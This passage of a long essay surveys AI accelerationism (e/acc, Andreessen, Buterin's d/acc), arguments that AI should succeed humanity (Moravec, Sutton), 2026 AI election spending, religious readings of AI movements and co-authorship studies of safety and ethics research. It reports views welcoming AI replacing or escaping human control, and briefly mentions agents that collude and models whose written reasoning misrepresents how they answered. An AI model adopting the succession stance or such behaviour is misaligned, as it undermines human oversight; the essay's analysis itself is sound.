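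Accelerationists have a better defence if they say openly that intelligence and consciousness are good, and that more of both is better. The case for speed then follows more naturally, but longtermists such as Bostrom start from a similar value and argue for caution, because extinction would mean losing everything. The two groups differ in their beliefs about risk. Beff Jezos says there is no need to worry about "zombie" machines, which would be intelligent but not conscious, because conscious machines would outcompete them. He offers no evidence for this, and bacteria have outlasted many species that were more intelligent.

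The most persuasive part of the notes is about variety. Regulators must rely on simple models of a complicated society, and they lose information as it travels up to them. Beff Jezos therefore prefers to let many people experiment and keep what works. He cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. This is a good argument when failures stay local, since a bad product harms its users and everyone else learns from it. But it works badly if a single failure can reach everyone, because there may be nobody left to learn from it. If 1,000 developers each had an independent 0.1% chance of releasing something that kills everybody, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did.

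### Andreessen's case for markets

Andreessen's case starts from the enormous rise in living standards since the eighteenth century. Economies can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving technology. Populations are starting to shrink and resources have limits, so in his view only technology can keep growth going. He thinks markets direct technology well because prices carry information that no central planner could collect. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of new technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the rest goes to society.

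His best example of the harm caution can do is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, and the country built only a fraction of them. Where coal filled the gap, its smoke killed people. Those deaths were harder to notice than a reactor accident would have been, so they did little to discredit the caution that led to them. Delaying AI in medicine could do the same kind of harm.

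This is a strong argument against ignoring the harm done by delay, but Andreessen goes much further and calls for scrapping the precautionary principle. That would make sense only if the risk of catastrophe were negligible, because even a small reduction in extinction risk can justify a delay in which many people die. The manifesto gives no estimate of the risk. In another 2023 essay, he argued that AI is not alive and has no goals, so it is a category error to think it will decide to kill humanity. His case for speed therefore depends on seeing AI as a tool. Someone who shared all his economics but saw AI as an agent could want it stopped.

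He also dismisses the fear of mass unemployment. He cites David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others, and concludes that free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology. The theory suggests that people will have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that they can live on the proceeds. If a machine that costs $1 an hour does as much in an hour as a person does in ten, no employer has reason to pay the person more than 10 cents an hour for that work.

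### Buterin's amendment

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered the manifesto in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done immense good and that people underrate the harm done by delay, but he argued that some technologies should be accelerated more than others. He called his proposal d/acc, or defensive accelerationism. The *d* can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. Its supporters would speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters that stop infections, and software that is hard to hack.

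Defensive technology addresses the weakest point in the argument from variety by helping to contain failures. Free experiment is much safer when one person's failure can't spread. Buterin also wants to avoid giving control to a single government or company, so he prefers defences that many people can run for themselves.

Favouring defensive technologies is difficult because the same technology often helps both attackers and defenders. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Andreessen could also object that choosing which technologies to favour requires the foresight he thinks planners lack. Buterin can reply that funding defensive work takes less foresight than banning everything else. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he went beyond defence and suggested legal liability for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's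 available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. He still believes in progress and distrusts central power, but he takes the danger seriously, and his agenda now overlaps a good deal with the AI safety community's.

### A worthy successor

The idea that machines should inherit the future is much older than e/acc. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, predicted that in about fifty years robots would surpass people in mind and body. He wrote that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. The Futurist (1999) quotes him describing intelligent machines as children of our minds that will "share our goals and values".

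Moravec is one of the best-known advocates of succession, yet for the meantime he proposed some of the strictest controls on AI that anyone has suggested. In the 1994 talk, he expected fully automated companies by about 2050 and thought people should tax them, deny robots the vote and build the law into the companies' software. Law-abiding robots would band together against any that went rogue. He had few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build them to enjoy it.

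Its most prominent advocate today is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably succeed today's humans. His first reason is that nobody governs the world as a whole, so nobody can decide the matter for everyone. The second is that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and the third is that they won't stop at the human level. The fourth is that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

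Each of these is plausible, though the first proves less than it seems to. Countries have restricted nuclear tests and ozone-destroying chemicals without a world government, so they might at least delay superintelligence. The argument also applies equally to a wise successor and to one that covers the planet in paperclips. Sutton accepts that some possible outcomes are bad.

Sutton welcomes designed minds, which he describes as a great stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He says that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) compares controlling AI with controlling people and opposes centralising control of either out of fear. He argues that if AI is the universe's inevitable next step, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".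 He also argued, at an event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

Patel replied that kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human too and people would rightly worry about handing power to a new generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over the world's future and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist on one's own version of it. He also said it is very important that change be voluntary. That condition seems hard to reconcile with succession. Many people would refuse to be replaced if asked, and people who choose to use a helpful machine have not thereby agreed to the combined result of a billion such choices.

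Belief in succession also gives little reason to hurry. If succession is inevitable, it will happen even after a pause. According to NUS News, Sutton expects superintelligent agents to take several decades to develop, although he thinks the result will be an "unalloyed good". An essay from the research organisation Forethought on whether humanity should hand the future over to AIs treats when to do so as a largely separate question. It does warn that preventing a handover in the short term makes one less likely ever to happen. This is a reason to oppose a permanent ban, but a much weaker reason to oppose waiting ten years to find out what the successors would value.

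### Why LeCun is not an accelerationist in this sense

LeCun argues against slowing AI development and regards fears of extinction as science fiction, so critics sometimes group him with the accelerationists. But he bases his position mainly on his judgment that competent engineers can keep AI under control, and he has no theory about the purpose of the universe.

If strong evidence appeared that advanced AI will escape human control, LeCun would have to reconsider, and so would Andreessen, whose manifesto promises that people will always be the masters of technology. The evidence alone would not refute Sutton, who already expects people to lose control in the long run, or Verdon, whose notes profess no particular allegiance to biological life. A safety researcher who wants to change LeCun's mind should bring experiments, while an argument with Sutton would be mostly about ethics.

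### What they build, and how many agree

Accelerationists tend to favour open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and once a company publishes them, anyone can run or modify the model. This appeals to people who want many competing AIs and distrust central control. It worries safety researchers because users can strip out a model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. But support for open weights is weak evidence that someone is an accelerationist. LeCun supports openness partly because he doesn't want a few companies to control the assistants through which people get their information, and many ethics researchers want open models so that they can inspect them. A company may also publish weights only to undercut a rival that charges for access.

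Verdon's company, Extropic, raised $14.1 million to build computers based on the thermodynamics of systems out of equilibrium, according to Turing Church's sympathetic essay *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. Ordinary chips suppress the random jostling of electrons, whereas Extropic's use it to generate the random samples that some AI models need. The product closely matches Verdon's philosophy, but that doesn't show that the philosophy came first. His training in physics could explain both, and because his company sells cheaper computation, he has a financial interest in a philosophy that celebrates using more of it.

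People who agree on little else oppose safety rules. In 2024, LeCun and Andreessen's firm both fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, and the governor vetoed it.

The big surveys of AI researchers didn't ask whether they accept any of these doctrines. The nearest thing is a question in the AI Impacts survey of 2023 about what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 16% chose "much faster" and 23% "somewhat faster", while 35% wanted slower progress and 27% the current pace. Even the 16% must include many people who just want better medicine soon, so accelerationists in the full sense are probably a small minority of researchers. (The London survey found that researchers who think AGI inevitable were keener on speed, but that too is a preference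 and not a doctrine.)

The movement's best-known voices fit that guess, since Andreessen is an investor and Verdon runs a company. The manifesto's 56 "patron saints" include Beff Jezos, many economists and the fictional industrialist John Galt, but very few AI researchers. The case for succession is the exception, since Moravec and Sutton spent their careers in research. Investors and founders have obvious financial reasons to want speed, but it is harder to see what Sutton gains by telling people to accept being replaced.

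### Money in the 2026 elections

Accelerationists can partly make up for their small numbers with money. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. A single rulebook is hard to square with the argument from variety, because fifty states trying different rules would be the kind of experiment that Beff Jezos recommends for governments. Andreessen could answer that strict state laws stop companies from experimenting. But a large AI company would also want one lenient rulebook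 for purely commercial reasons.

The network did badly, spending $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, points out that this was the only competitive general-election race it entered, and says industry groups did poorly while safety groups "won big". He expects Congress to fear the industry's money less and to pass a law early in 2027 that makes testing mandatory for the most powerful models.

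The results are weaker evidence about what voters think of accelerationism. Democrats won almost everywhere, and Stan cites Fortune's finding that most Republicans backed by either side lost. The investors' side also spent less than its opponents. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million from the investors' side and $44.4 million from safety groups and populist critics of AI. Some of the opposing money came from the industry too, since Anthropic is a major backer of Public First, the main network on the safety side.

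A June primary in New York is a better test because both leading candidates were Democrats. The industry network Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The industry network helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

### A common enemy

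Leading accelerationists and safety researchers both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised. It appeared on 18 November, two weeks after the elections and just before Anthropic's shares started trading. The signatories argue that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They say it warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and they accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

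Verdon signed, as did George Hotz, who founded the AI company tiny corp, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Other signatories include Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who has attacked both longtermism and e/acc. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but see the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance serves the greater good.

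The wording made this possible, because the signatories urge people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" without saying whether anyone should build the technology. Soares can read this as a complaint about recklessness, and Verdon as a complaint about power. Someone in Verdon's position has no reason to object to self-improving AI itself, but a company that seeks to lead the field and shape its regulation is close to the central control his notes condemn. Some signatories also have commercial reasons to object, since Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models.

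Most accelerationists would be as unconvinced as Soares by Carlsmith's argument for joining Anthropic, which is that a careful company at the frontier does more good than harm. Soares thinks care won't be enough to make superintelligence safe, while an accelerationist is more likely to think the company's warnings are exaggerated or a way to keep competitors out.

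## Whether these commitments are religious and whether it matters

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect had written online that he feared AI would cause human extinction. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Andreessen blamed "an apocalypse cult". Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) also quotes Émile Torres, who thinks that Andreessen and the people he was criticizing belong to the same faith.

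Calling a view of AI religious can mean that it descends from religious ideas, that the movement around it resembles a religion, or that people believe it for religious reasons. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. But chemistry descends partly from alchemy, and chemists don't believe in the philosopher's stone. Football supporters gather every week, sing together and wear special clothes, but most can still reason about why their team lost. The claim about reasons matters most for how far to trust a researcher's risk estimate, because someone who believed in superintelligence purely on faith would keep believing in it regardless of experimental results.

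### Descent from religious ideas

The historian David Noble made, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the fullest case that these commitments descend from religion. He argues that Europeans have linked invention with salvation for about a thousand years. In the ninth century the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena treated the practical arts as part of humanity's original likeness to God, so practising them could help people recover what they had lost in the Fall. Francis Bacon hoped that science would restore Adam's command over nature. Noble finds similar hopes among twentieth-century nuclear, space and genetic engineers, and among AI researchers who dreamed of freeing the mind from the body.

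Noble's evidence is strongest for people like Bacon, who stated his religious purpose. For AI, Noble relies largely on enthusiasts such as Moravec, and an engineer who talks about immortality may be using religious language without holding religious beliefs. Noble also chose examples that fit his thesis. Alan Turing was an atheist, and a historian looking for irreligious engineers would find plenty.

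Russian Cosmism, which Torres counts in *TESCREAL* among the roots of today's ideas about AI, is a more direct link to religion. Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Orthodox librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to bring all its dead ancestors back to life, and to settle other planets to make room for them. Transhumanists who arrange to have their bodies frozen similarly hope that science will revive them, though few share Fedorov's faith in God.

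Religious origins don't make an idea false. Bayes' rule, which atheists also use, came from two Nonconformist clergymen, Thomas Bayes and Richard Price. A participant in the discussion of *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* recalls that Price took an interest in the rule partly because he thought it proved the existence of God.

### Resemblance to religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci found much the same plot in popular books by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The apocalypses describe a world torn between good and evil and promise that God will soon replace it with a perfect one, where the faithful will live in new bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil's version, the struggle is between the mind and the limits of biology, evolution rather than God guarantees victory, and people enter the new world by copying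 their minds into machines.

Geraci also did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. Most of the researchers he met were focused on building robots and gave little thought to transcendence. The idea appealed more to users of the virtual world Second Life, some of whom liked the thought of living there permanently. He concluded that apocalyptic promises mattered mainly outside the laboratory, where they helped win attention and money for the field. What the most famous researchers write may therefore not reflect what others in the field believe. But the fieldwork covered one laboratory in the 2000s, before companies made AGI their official goal, and there seems to be no comparable fieldwork from inside a frontier company.

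The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied how people talk about AI online. One of her cases is Roko's Basilisk, a 2010 LessWrong post which suggested that a future superintelligence might punish anyone who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it. The idea frightened some readers, and Yudkowsky removed the post. Singler compares the idea with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. She has also collected social media posts in which people say that an algorithm has "blessed" them, for example with work or an audience.

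Some of those posts are jokes, and most come from the public, so they reveal little about AI researchers. But they show how easily people apply religious ideas to a powerful system they can't see into. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which Singler wrote with the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, predicts that religious and political movements centred on AI will keep growing. It compares them with Spiritualism, which arose in the nineteenth century as the telegraph made it normal to receive messages from people far away.

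The AI safety community fits Geraci's pattern less well than Kurzweil does. The old apocalypses reassured the faithful that their side would win, whereas Yudkowsky tells his readers that they will probably die and that nothing in the universe will save them. The e/acc notes, which refer to the "will of the universe", are closer to the old apocalypses.

The safety community's social life does resemble a church's in some ways, though. Many rationalists, as members of the community around LessWrong call themselves, gather each December for a secular solstice with songs and speeches. Torres, who grew up evangelical and then became a transhumanist, says that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Friendship and ritual attract people to a group and make it painful to leave, which could influence members' risk estimates whether or not anyone calls the group a religion.

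### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and Torres made the best-known case against these movements in a 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies:

- transhumanism;
- Extropianism;
- singularitarianism, the belief that superhuman AI is coming and that people should help it arrive;
- cosmism, which in its modern form looks forward to people merging with technology and spreading through space;
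- rationalism;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres draw on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. They trace the bundle to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century through Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. They argue that the old prejudices survive, citing offensive statements by prominent members and a preoccupation with IQ. They also find an eschatology, a doctrine about humanity's final fate, in which AGI brings either paradise or doom.

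Their most ambitious claim is that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even though many people working on it don't hold them. There is considerable historical evidence for this. Torres points out in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Summit, a conference that led to DeepMind's first funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Anthropic's early money came partly from people close to effective altruism.

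These ideas helped start the race, but it is much less clear that they keep it going, because companies with no history with them joined once AI began to make money. Torres replies that no complete explanation of the race can leave out any of the seven ideologies. That may be true, but it doesn't make them the main cause. A complete explanation would also have to include video games, whose players paid for much of the early development of the chips that AI runs on.

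Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate safety tests for a system meant to do everything, because nobody can say what it should and shouldn't be used for. They recommend building systems with a defined purpose instead. This is a good engineering argument, and it doesn't depend on the paper's historical claims.

### What the critics answer

The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan gives the most detailed reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepting that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that intelligence descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan compares this to how much Republicans and Democrats would seem to agree on to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in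 it. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

Torres attributes the quarrel between those who fear AI and the accelerationists to the "narcissism of small differences". On this reading, both Yudkowsky and Verdon ultimately want superintelligent, conscious beings to fill the universe. They differ mainly over whether those beings must share human values, and so over whether to wait. That disagreement is serious even if they share a goal, because one side thinks going ahead now would be fatal, and anyone deciding what to do about AI this year needs to know whether to wait.

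Torres also requires members of the bundle to want a posthuman future, in which radically altered people or their machine successors take over from humans as we know them. Everyone in the bundle therefore shares this vision by definition, and the open question is how many AI researchers belong to the bundle. Torres says nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One commenter guessed that 5–10% of adults there are, and under 20% of employees at technology companies. Neither claim comes from a survey, and none of the large surveys of AI researchers included a question about transhumanism.

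Fear of AI doesn't require the bundle. Torres rejects all seven of its ideologies and still thinks that any attempt to realise their utopia will end in human extinction. Brennan argues that the real dispute is over facts, since people who expect AI to kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI more than about the climate, whatever their philosophy. This goes a little too far, because moral views still affect priorities when a project would reduce the risk only slightly.

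The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores strands of AI's history that don't fit it. Gebru and Torres intended the word as a criticism of people they consider dangerous. Torres compares transhumanists' dislike of the label to a natural reluctance to be called eugenicists. But Andreessen once tried to adopt it, and Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* reports that his Twitter profile included "TESCREAList" for a while.

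*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the same method to the critics. It gives them an even longer acronym, R9PRESENTATIONALism, and traces their suspicion of progress to Catholic and Anglican polemics against Calvinism. Readers asked whether it was satire, and its author insisted that the history was serious. A commenter objected that Gebru and Torres don't oppose progress as such, only what they see as fantasies about it. Either way, the exercise exposes a weakness in the method. Nearly every major idea in Europe and America has some Christian source, so a determined critic can find one for any opponent's views.

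### When the prophecy fails

Arguments about whether these commitments descend from religion or resemble it could go on indefinitely. One possible test of whether people hold a belief for religious reasons, rather than ordinary ones, is whether they keep believing it when its predictions fail.

This idea owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, who expected a flood in December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the most committed members believed more firmly and began looking for converts. Festinger attributed this to the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts. He argued that people who have given up jobs and friends for a belief can't easily drop it,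 but they can reduce the discomfort by persuading others to share it.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, examined newly opened archives and found nearly the opposite of what the book reported. Martin recanted, the group broke up and its efforts to win converts stopped. A post about Kelly's work, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, lists some of the researchers' misconduct, including fabricating psychic messages. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

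Researchers doubted how general the effect was long before that. In 1960 about a hundred members of a Pentecostal group spent 42 days in underground shelters, waiting for a nuclear attack. The psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden found that the members kept their faith when the attack didn't come, but made no special effort to convert anyone. Some religious believers evidently keep their faith after a failed prophecy and others don't, so persistence is a poor marker of religion.

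Continuing to believe a theory after a failed prediction can also be reasonable. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a theory that gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date, while the rival theory gives it no chance by then. If the date passes without AGI, their odds on the theory should halve from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67%. A second miss of the same kind should bring them to 50% and a third to 33%. A critic may see only that the prediction failed and the person still believes the theory, but someone at 67% after one miss has reasoned correctly. They would be protecting the belief if they were still at 80% after three misses.

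Groups are harder to judge than individuals because their membership changes. Suppose six members of a group give catastrophe a 60% probability and four give it 10%, for an average of 40%. After a failed forecast, everyone lowers their estimate by a fifth, to 48% and 8%, and the four doubters leave. The average among those who remain is now 48%, so the group looks more fervent even though every person became less worried. A fair test therefore has to track the people who leave as well as those who stay. Yudkowsky described this kind of selection in the essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, which used Festinger's study as a source, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on that study.

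The AI safety community has made predictions that failed. In its early years, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. When that didn't happen, he still expected superintelligence, though by then he had given up trying to build it quickly. Without a record of his probabilities at the time, it is hard to tell how much the failed prediction changed his views.

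Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029. Keeping that date for so long looked dogmatic when most experts expected human-level AI much later. Several prominent forecasters now expect it by 2029 too, so he may have been right.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have moved their predicted dates both later and earlier as measurements of progress came in, and they did so before the dates arrived. This differs from a doomsday group that only ever postpones its prophecy, and only after it has failed. The forecasters' belief that unaligned superintelligence would be deadly is harder to test, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

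Sceptics have also made predictions that failed. Bender has kept her view of language models despite one such failure, and hardly anyone would call that view religious. Academic theories, political loyalties and investments can all make people slow to change their minds.

### Identity, hope and technical belief

A religious commitment should also be part of who a person is, so that giving it up would feel like a betrayal. Psychologists can measure this. In a 2007 study of Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues described hypothetical peace deals that required each group to give up something it valued, such as land. Adding money to a deal made people angrier if they considered what they would give up sacred, but tended to make the deal more acceptable to people who merely valued it highly.

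No similar study of AI researchers seems to exist, but someone could ask accelerationists what compensation would make a year's pause acceptable, and safety researchers what benefits would justify launching a superintelligence with a 5% risk of extinction. Treating the offer itself as an insult would suggest a sacred value, while naming acceptable terms would suggest ordinary caution or enthusiasm.

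Without one, there are only anecdotes, and they support different conclusions. Torres describes leaving the movement as becoming an "ardent apostate". Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares to speak freely, which shows conviction, though a secular whistleblower might have done the same. Brennan told Religion News Service about regularly going to parties where half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct". Although that division sounds sectarian, members of hostile sects don't usually socialize with each other. For many of these people, belonging to the community apparently matters more than any particular doctrine about what to do.

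The most direct test would compare how well religious-sounding hopes and technical beliefs predict researchers' risk estimates. A survey could ask researchers whether they hope AI will save them from death and whether they think humanity's purpose is to spread intelligence through the universe. It could also ask whether they think current methods will lead to AGI and whether training tends to produce systems with goals of their own. If researchers with the same technical beliefs still gave very different risk estimates depending on their hopes, that would support the religious explanation. Finding almost no difference would be strong evidence against it.

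None of the main surveys allows this comparison. Bao asked only about ordinary religion, and Field asked about technical beliefs but not hopes of immortality. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the roots of the disagreement, but not for beliefs about salvation.

Anyone designing such a survey will have to decide what the religious explanation predicts. Hope for eternal life could make a person want to hurry, since people are dying now, or to be careful, since one mistake could end everything. Yudkowsky took both positions within a few years and kept the hope throughout. If the religious explanation fits high and low estimates of risk equally well, it can't explain why those estimates differ.

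### Openly religious views of AI

Very few people in the field have openly worshipped AI. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church in California, the Way of the Future, to worship an AI that its members would build. Wendland (2022), in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, told a Catholic gathering in Germany that the church "did not last long". Levandowski closed it and gave its roughly $175,000 to the NAACP's legal defence fund, though he later spoke of reviving the church.

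Established religions offer a better comparison, because nobody disputes that their commitments are religious. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, on the grounds that human understanding involves a body, relationships and an openness to truth and to God. Most of its practical concerns would be familiar to the AI ethics community: jobs, inequality, surveillance, misinformation, environmental damage and the power of a few companies.

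The note also discusses the existential risk from autonomous weapons, which could threaten whole regions or even humanity. The Vatican thus takes extinction seriously even though it rejects the idea that machines can have minds like ours. The note also warns that treating an artefact as God is idolatry, and that people who do so end up worshipping themselves. Torres, in criticising Silicon Valley, agrees with Catholic theology on that point.

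Pope Leo XIV took his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on workers and capital. He signed his own encyclical on AI on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* lists its subjects as the ethics of AI, the future of work, the integrity of truth and a growing "culture of power". The encyclical applies principles the Church has long taught, including human dignity and solidarity. This continuity suggests that the Church's priorities for AI come mainly from its social teaching and would have been similar for another new technology.

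That hasn't kept Catholics out of the debate about stopping AI. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, notes that the pope had been talking about a pause long before the uproar of September 2026. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed a public statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Yet he is critical of the movements that first raised the alarm. *TESCREAL* (2026), a post on a religious blog, quotes him using "TESCREAL", Gebru and Torres's term, for the ideology he sees spreading through Silicon Valley.

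American evangelicals independently reached some of the same conclusions. In 2019, Southern Baptist leaders organised a statement of principles that covers bias, work, privacy and war. It accepts that AI will far surpass many human abilities, but holds that no AI could ever have the same worth as a human being, because only people bear the image of God.

Religion seems to matter most to the question of what, if anything, people owe AIs. Most of Field's respondents accepted that some AIs may deserve moral consideration. Christian bodies that base human dignity on a special relationship with God have a reason to resist that idea, or at least to rank an AI's claims far below a person's. They would probably put less money into research on AI welfare. Their priorities on jobs, weapons and surveillance look much like those of secular critics.

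Official statements don't show what religious researchers work on, and no study seems to compare their agendas with those of secular colleagues. Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an evangelical Christian, founded the field of affective computing, which studies how machines can recognise and respond to emotion. She later co-founded a company whose wristband detects epileptic seizures. Her faith may well have influenced that choice, but many researchers who don't share it would also consider the problem worth a career.

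## How funding, employers and colleagues affect the choice of agenda

Researchers also need a salary, equipment and colleagues. The main alternative to the view that worldviews shape agendas is that institutions choose the agendas and researchers adopt beliefs that fit them. If so, we would expect researchers to change topic when their funder or employer changes, whatever they believed before, and their opinions to depend heavily on where they work.

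### Who writes papers with whom

Colleagues are the easiest influence to observe, because scientists put their names on joint work. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 AI safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025. They excluded everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 of the 20,690 authors. Within this group, 83.1% of co-authorship ties linked two safety authors or two ethics authors.

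Sociologists call this tendency to work with people of one's own group homophily. If people chose co-authors at random, about 51% of ties would stay within a field, compared with the 83.1% found. Of the 4,564 authors, 1,233 wrote only about safety and 1,003 only about ethics. They could form 759,528 pairs within safety, 502,503 within ethics and 1,236,699 across the two fields.

That baseline omits the 2,328 authors who wrote about both fields, but the 83.1% must include them. An author counts as purely safety only if none of their papers matched an ethics keyword, and as purely ethics only if none matched a safety keyword. A paper written jointly by a purely safety author and a purely ethics author would disqualify at least one of them, so ties among single-field authors would be 100% internal. Roytburg and Miller presumably put each mixed author in whichever field was closer. Between 50%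 and 66% of ties would then be internal by chance, depending on how the mixed authors divided.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the method. Two co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count towards both their labels. Suppose every author writes three papers, a coin toss decides each paper's field, and the majority decides the author's label. Two people who share one paper would then have the same label 62.5% of the time, rather than the 50% expected for two unrelated authors. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling labels among authors, but this can't correct for the effect of shared papers because shuffling removes it. The two fields are probably separate, but less so than the 83.1% figure suggests.

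The study's other well-known finding is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The detailed results, however, refer to authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With randomly shuffled field labels, the figure is 86.4%. A few prolific people connect the network regardless of how its members are labeled, so the concentration is little evidence of a divide between safety and ethics.

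A better measure of distance is the share of researcher pairs linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. Such chains link 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when labels are assigned at random. But they link only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, compared with 23.6% within safety. By this measure, the ethics community is too loosely connected for pressure from colleagues to explain much of what its members study.

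The labels also describe topics, not beliefs. The 114 safety keywords include "robustness" and "testing", and the 102 ethics keywords include "copyright" and "deepfakes". An engineer who tests a bank's chatbot for security holes could count as a safety researcher without ever worrying about extinction. Since the study doesn't separate people who share an employer from people who sought each other out, it can't show whether colleagues changed anyone's agenda.

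### Different reasons for studying the same problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. One of them read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers in their collection and assigned each up to three risks and three remedies. Software that manages workers, data collection without consent, and people's inability to contest automated decisions came up almost only in ethics papers. AI that improves itself, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer came up almost only in safety papers. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in their studies, while safety researchers hardly ever did.

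However, AI ethics and AI safety overlap a lot. Both fields study opaque models, weak governance, misleading benchmarks, undocumented training data, malicious use, and systems that fail when conditions change. Both also try to work out what people value and build it into AI. They often study the same problem for different reasons. Both want explanations of an AI's decisions, ethics researchers so that people can hold someone accountable when it fails, and safety researchers so that they can prevent the failure. When they study open-weight models, ethics researchers ask who is responsible for them, and safety researchers ask who might misuse them.

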